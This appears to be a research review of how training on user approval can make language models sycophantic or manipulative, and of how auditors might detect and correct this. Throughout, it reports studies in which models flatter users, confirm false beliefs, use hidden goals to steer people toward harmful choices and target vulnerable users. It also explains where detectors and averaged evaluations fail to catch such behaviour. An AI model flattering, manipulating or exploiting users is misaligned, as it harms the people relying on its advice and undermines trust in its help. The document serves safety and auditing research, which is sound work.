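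One possible cause of reward-seeking is variety in the training tasks. Suppose training covers 100 kinds of task in equal amounts. A trick that works on one kind is useful in 1 percent of training, whereas working out what the grader rewards is useful in all of it. *Physics of RL* formalizes this idea in a toy model, in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even from a low starting probability. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to let researchers test explanations like this one.

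None of this is direct evidence about training on user approval. The grader in the coding tests was an automated program, which has loopholes but no cognitive biases, and Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. They suggest that a model could think about graders when it writes code but rely on simpler habits of pleasing users when it chats. But if a model did carry over its strategy of thinking about the grader to conversation, it would have to work out what makes the particular user click the thumbs-up.

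### How much depends on the simulations

Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble and instructed simulated users to reward harmful answers. Their experiments therefore show what training does when some people reward such answers, but don't measure how often real people do. Even this result wasn't obvious beforehand, since the model had been through safety training and found the harmful answers by random variation alone.

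They reply to the charge of unrealism that a small gameable minority is enough. This is a good reply, but it depends on how easily a model can recognize that minority. As with the hotel's naive guests, targeting is worthwhile only if enough of the people singled out are gameable. If 2 percent of users are gameable, and some cue appears in 90 percent of them and 5 percent of everyone else, most users who show the cue will not be gameable.

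The simulated users were probably easier to tell apart than real ones, because Claude wrote each group's backgrounds from a different instruction and the assistant could read them before it answered. Real people give less clear signs of which group they belong to, although an assistant that remembers months of conversation has much more information than a short profile contains. Paid annotators should be safer from being targeted individually. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

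They did not test real users, which would have been expensive and hard to justify with a chatbot that encourages drug use. They cite Wen and colleagues and argue that results from anonymous evaluators probably understate what could happen with users a model has information about. That seems right for factual mistakes, but an evaluator who misses an error in a program under time pressure is rather different from a user who rewards a chatbot for supporting a relapse. Wen and colleagues also did not test whether a model could identify the people most likely to be fooled, so the evidence for targeting comes only from simulated users.

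The models were also small, and by late 2026 they are old. It isn't clear whether stronger models would exploit users more or less. A stronger model should be better at recognizing gameable users and finding subtle ways to please them, but it may also start with more reliable safety training, which leaves less harmful behaviour to amplify. The effect of longer conversations is also unclear. Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two, but they put this down to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

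## Do real users approve of answers that work against them?

The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiments rewarded bad advice because the researchers told them to, but real users sometimes do so without being told. Training makes a harmful answer more common only if people like it more than the better answer the assistant could have given to the same prompt, and records of real use rarely show whether they would have preferred the better one. Experiments can compare the two, and they suggest that people often prefer an assistant that affirms them to one that challenges them, but don't always want more affirmation than current assistants give.

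### What Claude's users liked

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had Claude models grade the transcripts. They looked for three ways a conversation could lead someone astray. In reality distortion, the user may come away with a false belief, for instance because Claude agrees that the government is plotting against them. In value judgment distortion, the user leaves a moral question to Claude, such as whether they are a good person. In action distortion, the user hands over a decision or action that depends on their values, such as what to write to a partner they want to leave. The researchers refer to the "potential" for each, because a transcript seldom shows what someone truly values or what they did afterwards.

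Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, which would still be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. With moderate cases included, the three kinds together appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 percent of those about software development. In the conversations that could distort someone's view of reality, Claude rarely invented anything. More often it validated what the user already believed, and the user built on that and returned for more validation.

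The researchers examined a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This held across topics, so the difference isn't just a result of people rating relationship advice more generously than code.

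Sharma and colleagues note that they don't know how the same users would have rated a different answer. Without that comparison, a higher approval rate for flagged conversations doesn't show that users reward the flagged behaviour. Suppose 70 percent of all rated conversations get a thumbs-up, and 80 percent of the flagged ones do. The people in the flagged conversations may have been lonely and grateful for any attentive reply, and might have given a thumbs-up to 85 percent of better answers. The reward gap for the flagged behaviour would then be negative, and weak optimization would make it rarer. The ratings also cover whole conversations, so a user may have liked nine sensible replies and barely noticed the one that was flagged.

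A developer's reward model may not favour the same answers as its users either. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model to select the highest-scoring answer from sets of different sizes (best-of-N selection). Selecting from larger sets barely raised or lowered the share of disempowering answers.

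### Errors that people notice

Sharma and colleagues also looked for actual distortion, and found signs that the user had adopted a false belief in 0.048 percent of the conversations in the week's sample. Some of these users cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed. In another 0.018 percent, people had acted against their own values. Typically they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, and some wrote, "It wasn't me."

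Among the rated conversations, approval was above average where users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had visibly acted on distorted values or plans. The researchers infer that people can lose touch with reality without noticing. An investor who now wrongly believes that his friend's start-up is safe has no reason to give a thumbs-down, unlike a man whose girlfriend has blocked him because of a message Claude wrote.

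This explanation is plausible, but the method itself creates part of the difference. The classifier identified distorted actions partly by expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to praise it. It identified false beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which people make when they are pleased. We therefore can't use the comparison to determine how many errors users notice.

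It does illustrate a limit of ratings, which can correct a mistake only if the user discovers it and returns to report it. If the investor loses his savings two years later, the database will still contain his thumbs-up.

### Sycophantic advice about real conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*), first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several open ones, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human answers endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time, and the models' average rate was 48 percent higher. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with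 51 percent of them. Given 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed 47 percent.

The study's best-known result is that AI affirmed users 49 percent more often than humans did. This appears to mean 49 percentage points, because humans endorsed none of the selected Reddit posts and a relative increase from zero is undefined. If so, the models endorsed the user's action in roughly 87 percent of ordinary requests for advice. These requests make for a fairer comparison than the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero because of how the researchers chose them.

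Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either backed them or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either backed or criticized them. Those whose chatbot backed them felt 25 percent more in the right than those whose chatbot criticized them, and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read support.

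People nevertheless preferred the replies that backed them. They rated these replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the source more, and said they were more likely to return to it. Some described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". In one experiment, some participants were told that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the AI less, but its support swayed them just as much.

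Random assignment gives these experiments a comparison that the Claude ratings lack. But they are less informative about who was harmed, because nobody established who was at fault in the 800 real conflicts. Some of the people who felt vindicated may have been right. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so the results may reflect participants' dislike of criticism more than their liking for support. The researchers say people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

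*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot. In one study, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a neutral or a sycophantic version. Those who used the sycophantic version were no more likely to blame the other person and no less likely to consider that person's perspective. So the results in *Science* may be partly due to criticism helping people, rather than only to flattery harming them. This distinction matters little for training on approval, because if the critical answer is the one that helps, people still gave the helpful answer the lower rating.

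### Wanting comfort

People who prefer a sycophantic answer may have judged it correctly. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without telling them which was which, and then choose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one, and they tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Someone who wants to feel understood after a bad day isn't making a mistake by choosing the chatbot that seems to understand them best.

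The same may be true of people who let an assistant decide for them. Sharma and colleagues accept that their ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and don't regard deference as harmful in itself. A person who writes badly may be wise to have Claude draft a difficult letter. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines what users write about ChatGPT's sycophancy and finds similar disagreement. Some complained that praise from a chatbot that validates everything is worthless, while others valued the validation as a kind of therapy.

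Comfort can still have drawbacks that people don't foresee. In their longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 people either discuss personal matters with one of the three chatbots every other day for three weeks, or use no chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt better after conversations, found them more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. They also reported less satisfaction with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people. The difference is small, and not everyone would mind it, but a rating given at the end of a conversation could hardly have captured it.

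An approval signal also doesn't record what the user was looking for. One user gives a thumbs-up because she felt cared for, and another because he thinks the advice is sound. If a reward model treats both ratings as evidence of a good answer, the assistant may learn to comfort people who wanted an honest opinion about their savings.

### How much flattery people want

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no simple preference for more sycophancy over less among their 1,500 participants. Such a preference would mean that approval kept pushing assistants towards sycophancy. Each participant faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to divide a portfolio or how much money to give a stranger, and first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly gave them no chatbot, an ordinary one, or one instructed to be more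 sycophantic.

The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, offering 63 percent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet on average it moved people away from that leaning, presumably because the opposing arguments contained information that was new to them. It also made their answers more accurate on questions that had a correct answer. In a survey of 249 experts, 82 percent had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further toward their initial leaning.

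The more sycophantic version lost most of this moderating effect. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current assistants may already offer about as much validation as users want. They also tested 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time.

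This is the best evidence against a runaway process, and it shows that a sycophantic answer can still help. It doesn't establish that the best available answer gets the most approval, because the experiment had no chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one, and it is easy to do better than no advice. The participants also had less at stake than a man asking a chatbot about a quarrel with his wife, who may badly want to hear that he was right.

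*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini's default behaviour with versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions, the objective version was accurate 81.9 percent of the time, the default version 59.6 percent and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 percent. About 400 people then each used one version, either to discuss a policy question or to get feedback on emails they had written.

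People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The two sycophantic versions scored no better than the default. With only about 50 people per version in each task, the study could have missed modest differences. The objective version's greater accuracy did not measurably improve people's emails, so people had little reason to reward it.

The experiments fit together fairly well if approval rises as an assistant becomes more affirming, then levels off or falls. Default models seem to be near the top of this curve. Further training on approval might then add little sycophancy, but it could still preserve this harmful habit, because a developer who tried to remove it would see ratings drop.

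### Advisers with a hidden aim

Flattery is only one way for an assistant to work against someone. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested advisers that tried to steer people to a bad choice. They gave 233 people three hypothetical problems, which were either purchases (such as a fitness tracker) or emotional difficulties (such as a conflict with a close friend). Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful tracker might cost less at first but require a subscription that took the buyer over budget.

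Participants rated the options, talked to an adviser built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. One adviser had instructions to help them. A second had a hidden instruction to promote a harmful option, and a third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics.

| | Helpful adviser | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
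| Purchases: found the adviser helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: found the adviser helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

The study's abstract gives slightly different purchase figures, 35.8 percent for the helpful adviser and 62.3 percent for the one with only a hidden goal, but the pattern is the same. The University of Bayreuth (2026) reports a newer investment experiment in which biased AI advice steered people away from the best option even when they would otherwise have chosen it.

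For purchases, the manipulative advisers scored 11 and 19 points lower on helpfulness than the helpful one, a gap too large to call the ratings comparable, as Sabour and colleagues do. Training on these ratings would favour the helpful adviser. For emotional problems, however, users gave nearly the same ratings to an adviser that led 13 percent of decisions astray and one that led 42 percent astray. Training on those ratings wouldn't teach an assistant to manipulate people, but it would do little to stop one that had another reason to, such as a reward for sales.

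Giving the adviser the list of tactics did not lead more people to switch to harmful options, but it made the adviser less popular. In the purchase scenarios, 29 percent of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the adviser had the list, compared with 13 percent when it had only the goal. Training on approval would therefore tend to remove the conspicuous tactics and leave the subtler steering, as with the companion apps' farewells.

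These advisers followed instructions and had not learned from ratings to manipulate. The problems were hypothetical, and each group had only about 40 people. The experiment is good evidence that people can like an adviser that misleads them, but not that they like it more than one that doesn't.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a developer relying on users' approval and later regretting it. The company began releasing the update on 24 April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

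The update combined the new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other changes, such as attempts to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they caused the sycophancy. It also found cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, but no evidence that memory generally does so.

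Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts without involving users. They covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked it. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version while others kept the old one. Users' favourable reactions in that test persuaded the company to launch.

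The A/B test relied on thumbs-up ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people used ChatGPT. OpenAI was therefore evaluating the model partly with the same signal it had just added to training. If users favoured agreeable answers in the ratings used for training, they would do so in the test too, so the good result was weak evidence that the answers were sound.

The expert testers' concerns were too vague to outweigh those numbers. Some worried about the model's tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

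By Sunday, two days after the release was complete, OpenAI had concluded from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. That might explain why a version that did well in a test was poorly received within days of its release. A user may enjoy one warm reply but begin to doubt the enthusiasm when every idea gets the same response.

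The episode shows that a sycophantic model can pass an approval test at a major developer. It is weaker evidence that thumbs-up ratings caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI made several changes at once and did not publish a version of the model trained without the new reward. The company's accounts also do not show how many people made worse decisions because of the update, though later lawsuits cite GPT-4o's behaviour.

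OpenAI promised to add sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback, but it did not promise to stop training on users' ratings.

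## How could an auditor detect learned exploitation?

An average score on a sycophancy evaluation can detect behavior that affects nearly all users, such as GPT-4o's flattery, but Williams and colleagues found that it can miss an assistant that exploits only a few. To detect this targeted exploitation, an auditor has to compare the assistant's replies to users who differ in one known respect and find out whether those users would have made the same choice if they had known more.

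### Why averages fail

Suppose an assistant exploits 2 percent of its users and does so in 80 percent of their conversations. If everyone uses it equally often, 1.6 percent of conversations are harmful. Suppose also that the auditor's judge, usually another language model, catches every harmful conversation and wrongly flags 2 percent of the clean ones. In 10,000 conversations, it flags the 160 harmful ones and about 197 clean ones, so only about 45 percent of its flags are correct.

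The overall flag rate doesn't help much either. It would be about 3.6 percent, compared with 2 percent for an assistant that harmed nobody, and an auditor who doesn't know the judge's exact error rate can't tell the two assistants apart.

Grouping conversations by user makes targeted users much easier to find. Suppose each person has ten conversations and the auditor picks out anyone with at least three flags. Among 1,000 users, she would pick out nearly all of the 20 targeted ones and, on average, fewer than one of the other 980. This assumes the judge's mistakes are independent, but a judge that mistakes one man's banter with his assistant for flattery will probably do so in all ten of his conversations. Grouping also requires each user's history, which developers have and outsiders usually don't.

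### Changing one sentence about the user

An auditor who can question the assistant directly can pose as a rare kind of user instead of searching for real ones. In matched probing, she sends two messages that are identical except for one sentence about the user, and compares the replies.

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Bohan Jiang and colleagues used this method on assistants that advise a company's customers. In one scenario, an airline passenger asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The researchers first asked each model 20 times without giving it a sales goal, and kept the scenario only if the model clearly preferred one option, which here was the refund. They then instructed the assistant to get the passenger to take the voucher, so any increase in voucher recommendations had to come from the instruction. Finally, they varied one sentence in the passenger's message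 to say either that money was extremely tight or that it was not an issue.

A reply counted as exploitative if it used the customer's situation to argue for the option the company wanted, or to pressure the customer to decide now or stop asking others. For example, one assistant told a passenger that, considering how tight things were, it strongly suggested the voucher.

A sales goal makes an assistant pushier with everybody, so the researchers measured targeting as a difference in differences:

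targeting effect = (rise in exploitative replies to the vulnerable customer) − (rise in exploitative replies to the matched customer).

Suppose the goal raises the share of exploitative replies from 4 to 24 percent when money is tight, and from 3 to 13 percent when it isn't. The targeting effect is then 20 − 10 = 10 percentage points.

The study covered 15 models and 540 everyday decisions, and produced 619,600 replies. Fourteen of the models followed the company's goal, and twelve used customers' distress or financial strain to promote it. The table gives the targeting effect, in percentage points, for the nine open models taken together.

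| What the customer disclosed | Openly stated goal | Goal the assistant must hide | Goal with points for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | +6.7 | +0.4 | +11.6 |
| Financial strain | +10.4 | +10.2 | +15.8 |
| Little knowledge | −3.4 | −0.7 | −8.4 |
| Nobody to talk to | 0.0 | −2.0 | −0.4 |

Customers who knew little about the subject fared better than those who claimed to know it well, perhaps because an assistant can flatter a customer's expertise. The models also differed widely. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the company's option in at most 2.1 percent of its replies, whatever its instructions. GPT-5.4-mini promoted it in 31.3 percent of replies when the goal was openly stated, but its targeting effect for financial strain was −6.7 points. It advised one customer who was short of money not to buy the seat selection it was supposed to sell. Gemini 3.6 Flash had targeting effects of 19.4 points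 for distress and 21.6 for financial strain.

### When there are only transcripts

A regulator reading complaints may have only finished conversations. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested whether a detector could tell exploitative replies from ordinary sales talk. Half the replies in each test set were exploitative, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Small language models trained for the task were right 79 percent of the time when they read only the reply, and up to 83 percent when they also read the customer's message. Larger models without this training averaged at most 62 percent.

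The customer's message matters because the same reply can be harmless to one person and exploitative to another. The researchers showed this by replacing the customer's disclosure with its opposite and relabelling the reply. Where the label changed, a detector that read only the reply could do no better than chance, while one that read both the message and the reply was right 96 percent of the time.

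The detectors did worse on replies to vulnerable customers, where an auditor would most want them to work. On the open models, one of the best detectors missed 15 to 29 percent of exploitative replies to these customers, compared with 8 to 16 percent for the matched customers. A comforting reply also mentions the customer's troubles, so it shares many words with an exploitative one. Detectors also did worse on a kind of vulnerability they hadn't seen in training. They ranked an exploitative reply above an ordinary sales pitch 73 percent of the time, down from 84 percent when training had covered that vulnerability.

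When assistants had to hide their goal, detectors trained on openly stated goals could barely tell whether a company's instruction had influenced a recommendation. Two human annotators judged correctly only 56 and 66 percent of the time. Training the detectors on several styles of instruction helped considerably, but an auditor may not know which styles to include.

A detector's flags are also less reliable when exploitation is rare. In a sample where 9.1 percent of replies were exploitative, the best detector found 67 percent of those replies, and 65 percent of its flags were correct. If only 1.6 percent of replies were exploitative, as in the example above, fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct at the same error rates.

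### From an operator's goal to a learned one

None of these results is evidence that training on approval teaches an assistant to target vulnerable people. The researchers wrote the goals into the assistants' instructions, as a company operating one might do. To test for learned exploitation, an auditor would remove the goal and send the same matched messages to two checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model, one from before the approval training and one from after it:

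effect of training = (change in exploitative replies to the susceptible user) − (change for the matched user).

The auditor would also need a different guess about which way the assistant might push, since there is no longer a company with a voucher to promote. A natural guess is that it pushes towards the option the user already leans towards, because raters tend to like agreement. The sentence she varies should describe how the user responds to advice as well as their circumstances. For example, an investor could write that he always goes with his gut, or that he always checks advice with his sister.

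Researchers have compared checkpoints for sycophancy, and their conflicting results show how easily such a comparison can mislead. *Don't Blame The Preferences* applied three sycophancy tests to three models with published training recipes. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One test challenged correct answers with increasingly forceful rebuttals, and the rate at which OLMo 3 gave in rose only from 60.5 to 63.8 percent. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank and colleagues tested the same model on different questions, with a single objection to each correct answer, and the rate rose from 12 to 32 percent. An auditor who ran only one of these tests could conclude either that preference training hardly mattered or that it more than doubled how often the model gave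 in.

How strongly a model prefers its own answer can also distort the comparison. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families. They measured the lead, in log-odds, of the model's own answer over a wrong one, and how much a user's suggestion reduced that lead. Suppose the correct answer leads by 1 before training and by 5 afterwards, and the suggestion reduces the lead by 2 both times. The model changes its answer only before training, although the suggestion had the same influence afterwards. An auditor should therefore compare checkpoints on questions where their answers had equal leads before the user's suggestion.

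With this correction, Yao and colleagues found two behaviours with different origins. Even base models deferred to a claim in the prompt, and did so more if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But base models mostly kept an answer they had already given when the user simply objected, while every checkpoint with later training gave in more often, including some that had only had supervised fine-tuning. Models with later training adopted a wrong answer suggested in the user's first message for 12 to 52 percent of the questions they could otherwise answer, compared with 61 to 100 percent when the user suggested it after the model had answered. A model could therefore improve on a single-message test while getting worse in conversation.

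Searching the training data for bad examples can miss the cause of learned exploitation. Blank and colleagues searched OLMo 3's preference data, about 260,000 examples, and found only 11 in which a user corrected a fact. In none of those did the assistant wrongly give in. Yet when the researchers trained on part of the data with the preferred and rejected answers swapped, the model gave in 0.6 percent of the time instead of 35 percent. The cause was spread across a great many ordinary-looking pairs, so a search for suspicious ones would not have found it.

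Outsiders can sometimes compare released versions instead. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) measured sycophancy in two Llama models that Meta built from the same pretrained weights. The rate fell from 39 percent in version 3.1 to 3.5 percent in version 3.3. The drop shows how much later training can change sycophancy, but not which part of Meta's update caused it. Training two copies of one checkpoint identically, except that only one gets the approval signal, would isolate the effect of approval, but only a developer can easily do this.

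### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

Probes and checkpoints show what an assistant writes but don't measure what people do afterwards. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured both in nine experiments for Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some discussed it with a Gemini model that had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. Others talked to a version that had the same goal and was explicitly told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

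In the policy conversations, the version with explicit instructions used such tactics in 30.3 percent of its replies, compared with 8.8 percent for the other version. Yet the two versions were about equally good at changing people's opinions on policy and getting them to sign a petition, and both did better than the cards. In the investment task, the explicit instructions led more people to hold their existing views more strongly, but did not get more people to switch sides or stake their bonus money. In the health task, they did lead more people to switch.

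People's beliefs changed less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those that disparaged other groups or sowed distrust. These are only correlations, and the model may have turned to fear when people were already resisting. But they fit Sabour and colleagues' finding that a list of psychological tactics failed to lead more people to harmful options. An auditor who ranked assistants by how many tactics they used could easily put them in the wrong order.

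An auditor who tests people in one country, or on one subject, cannot assume that the result holds elsewhere. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the model was most effective on investments and least effective on health.

Akbulut and colleagues counted success as moving people towards whichever side was assigned. Someone the model persuades to choose the safer of two funds may be better off. To establish harm, an auditor has to learn something about what the users want.

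### What each party can see

Outsiders, developers and users hold different pieces of the evidence.

| Who has it | Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Transcripts | The assistant used a tactic on someone | The cause is invisible, and clean conversations produce false alarms |
| Outsiders | Matched probes | The assistant treats a susceptible user differently | The auditor finds only the cues she thinks of |
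| Developers | Reward-gap tests | The reward favours the tactic | Habits can also spread from other prompts |
| Developers | Training conversations | When a tactic appeared and how it scored | Harmful replies may look ordinary |
| Developers | A/B logs | Which version users rate higher and use more | Users' errors affect the ratings too |
| Users | Later regret | Someone thinks the advice was bad | Bad luck also causes regret, and some harm stays hidden |
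| Users | Informed choice | Someone would have chosen differently | Somebody has to decide which facts to give |

Developers have the most evidence but rarely connect it. For example, a company could check whether users who rated a new version highly in an A/B test asked months later how to undo what they had done. Users also know things that don't appear in any log, such as whether a friend's start-up failed, but usually nobody asks them.

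### Regret

An auditor who searches transcripts for regret needs a strict rule, because people regret many things an assistant didn't cause. In their study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues told the model that classified transcripts to count regret only if the user linked it to something the assistant had led them to do. A remark such as "I'm so stupid" was not enough, and neither was a plan the user had not yet carried out. This rule avoids wrongly blaming the assistant, but it misses users who regret what they did and never return to say so.

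In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompts users to rate a chatbot conversation after it ends, and again when they receive an email on the same topic, such as a booking confirmation. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. Their trust in the answer changed in 40 of those conversations and fell in 32 of the 40. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that it had been repealed.

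That method is promising, but there is very little data behind it. Most of the conversations were about homework, and of the five ratings, only trust changed by a statistically significant amount, and barely so. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also didn't test a second answer for comparison, so the participants might have lost just as much trust in a better one.

Random assignment would fix this and also deal with luck. People may regret a sensible investment that loses money, but they won't regret terrible advice that makes them rich. If a developer randomly gives users one of two versions of the assistant, bad luck should be about equally common in both groups. If the groups are large, and 12 percent of users regret following one version's advice compared with 5 percent for the other, the difference is probably due to the advice.

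### Informed choice

An auditor can give some people the missing facts before they act, rather than wait for regret that may come years later or never. Suppose everyone in a test receives the assistant's usual reply about investing in a friend's company, and a randomly chosen half also read a short summary of how often start-ups fail and what the reply left out. If 40 percent of those who read only the reply would invest, compared with 15 percent of those who also read the summary, the reply led about 25 people in 100 to a choice they would have rejected had they known more. If both figures are 40 percent, the investors probably just want to back their friends.

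The auditor has to change something and see how people respond. Watching what users choose can't replace this test. Biechy and colleagues proved that choices alone may not reveal a fixed bias, and whether they can reveal confirmation bias is an open question.

The summary must not promote caution, so people with different views on the investment should agree on its wording. Facts also don't help much against some biases. A man who wants to stop drinking may know all the risks and still want encouragement to drink on a Friday night. Because this bias favors the present, it makes more sense to ask him on Monday what he would like the assistant to say on Friday.

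### A protocol

The following procedure combines these methods. The first step requires the developer's cooperation, though an outsider could use two released versions instead and be less certain about the cause.

1. Train two copies of the same checkpoint for the same length of time, one with the approval signal and one without it.
2. Write several hundred everyday decisions and vary one sentence about how susceptible the user is. Separately, vary what the user believes and what they want. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, show that varying these two independently can reveal how far an AI's advice follows the facts, even when an auditor cannot change the facts.
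3. Send the messages to both copies, in conversations of several turns, and calculate the difference in differences. If about a tenth of replies are exploitative, 1,000 replies in each of the four groups would measure it to within about 4 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if replies to the same decision resemble one another. Repeat any positive result on new decisions, because an auditor who tries 40 cues should expect about two to look significant by chance.
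4. Score the replies that became more common, and the ones they displaced, with the reward used in training. Then show one or the other to volunteers at random and record their immediate ratings. Stakes should be small, as they were for Akbulut and colleagues, who used invented funds and bonuses of a few dollars.
5. Give half the volunteers the relevant facts before they choose, and ask everyone some weeks later whether they would choose the same again.

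Treating users differently does not by itself show exploitation, because a good adviser does it too. Someone who is too anxious to think clearly may need a gentler reply, and someone who is short of money should hear about the refund first.

Suppose approval training makes an assistant more reassuring to anxious users, and they rate it more highly. If these users make the same choice after reading the facts, and don't regret it more often, the reassurance is good service. If far fewer of them make that choice once they know the facts, the reassurance influenced them through their anxiety, and training rewarded it. If they reject the choice and also rate the reassuring reply lower, the reassurance is a mistake that more approval training would tend to correct. If a copy of the assistant trained without approval is just as reassuring, the habit came from somewhere else, such as the pretraining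 data, and removing the approval signal won't fix it.

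## Can training on approval be corrected?

When an audit traces a harmful habit to approval training, the developer can penalize the habit, give less weight to ratings that look mistaken, collect ratings after people know how things turned out, or rely less on ratings overall. Several of these remedies have worked in experiments. But a penalty works only on a habit that someone has already identified, and suppressing one habit can encourage another.

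### Penalizing the behaviour

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from making sycophancy more common. They look for the policy that affirms false beliefs no more often than the base policy does, and otherwise stays as close as possible to what ordinary training would produce. They prove that only one policy fits this description. A developer can reach it by subtracting a penalty λ from the score of every answer that affirms a false belief:

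λ = max{0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀)}

As before, β is the optimization pressure, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(β·r) among affirming and correcting answers.

For the house buyer who believes that prices never fall, affirming answers scored 1.0 and correcting answers 0.5. The ratio m₁/m₀ is then e^(0.5β), so the penalty equals the difference in scores, 0.5, at any pressure. Subtracting it from the score of affirming answers leaves both kinds of answer at 0.5, and the affirming share stays at 20 percent instead of rising to 65 percent at a pressure of 4.

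When scores vary within a group, the penalty depends on the pressure. In the example, one affirming answer in ten tells a moving story and scores 3, while the rest score 0. The penalty is then zero at a pressure of 0.2, about 0.57 at a pressure of 1 and 1.36 at a pressure of 2. The penalty controls how often the assistant affirms her belief, but not how it does so. At a pressure of 2, a fifth of all answers still affirm it, but the moving story makes up 98 percent of those answers, up from 10 percent. If the story is more persuasive than crude flattery, she is worse off than with the base policy, even though the sycophancy rate hasn't changed.

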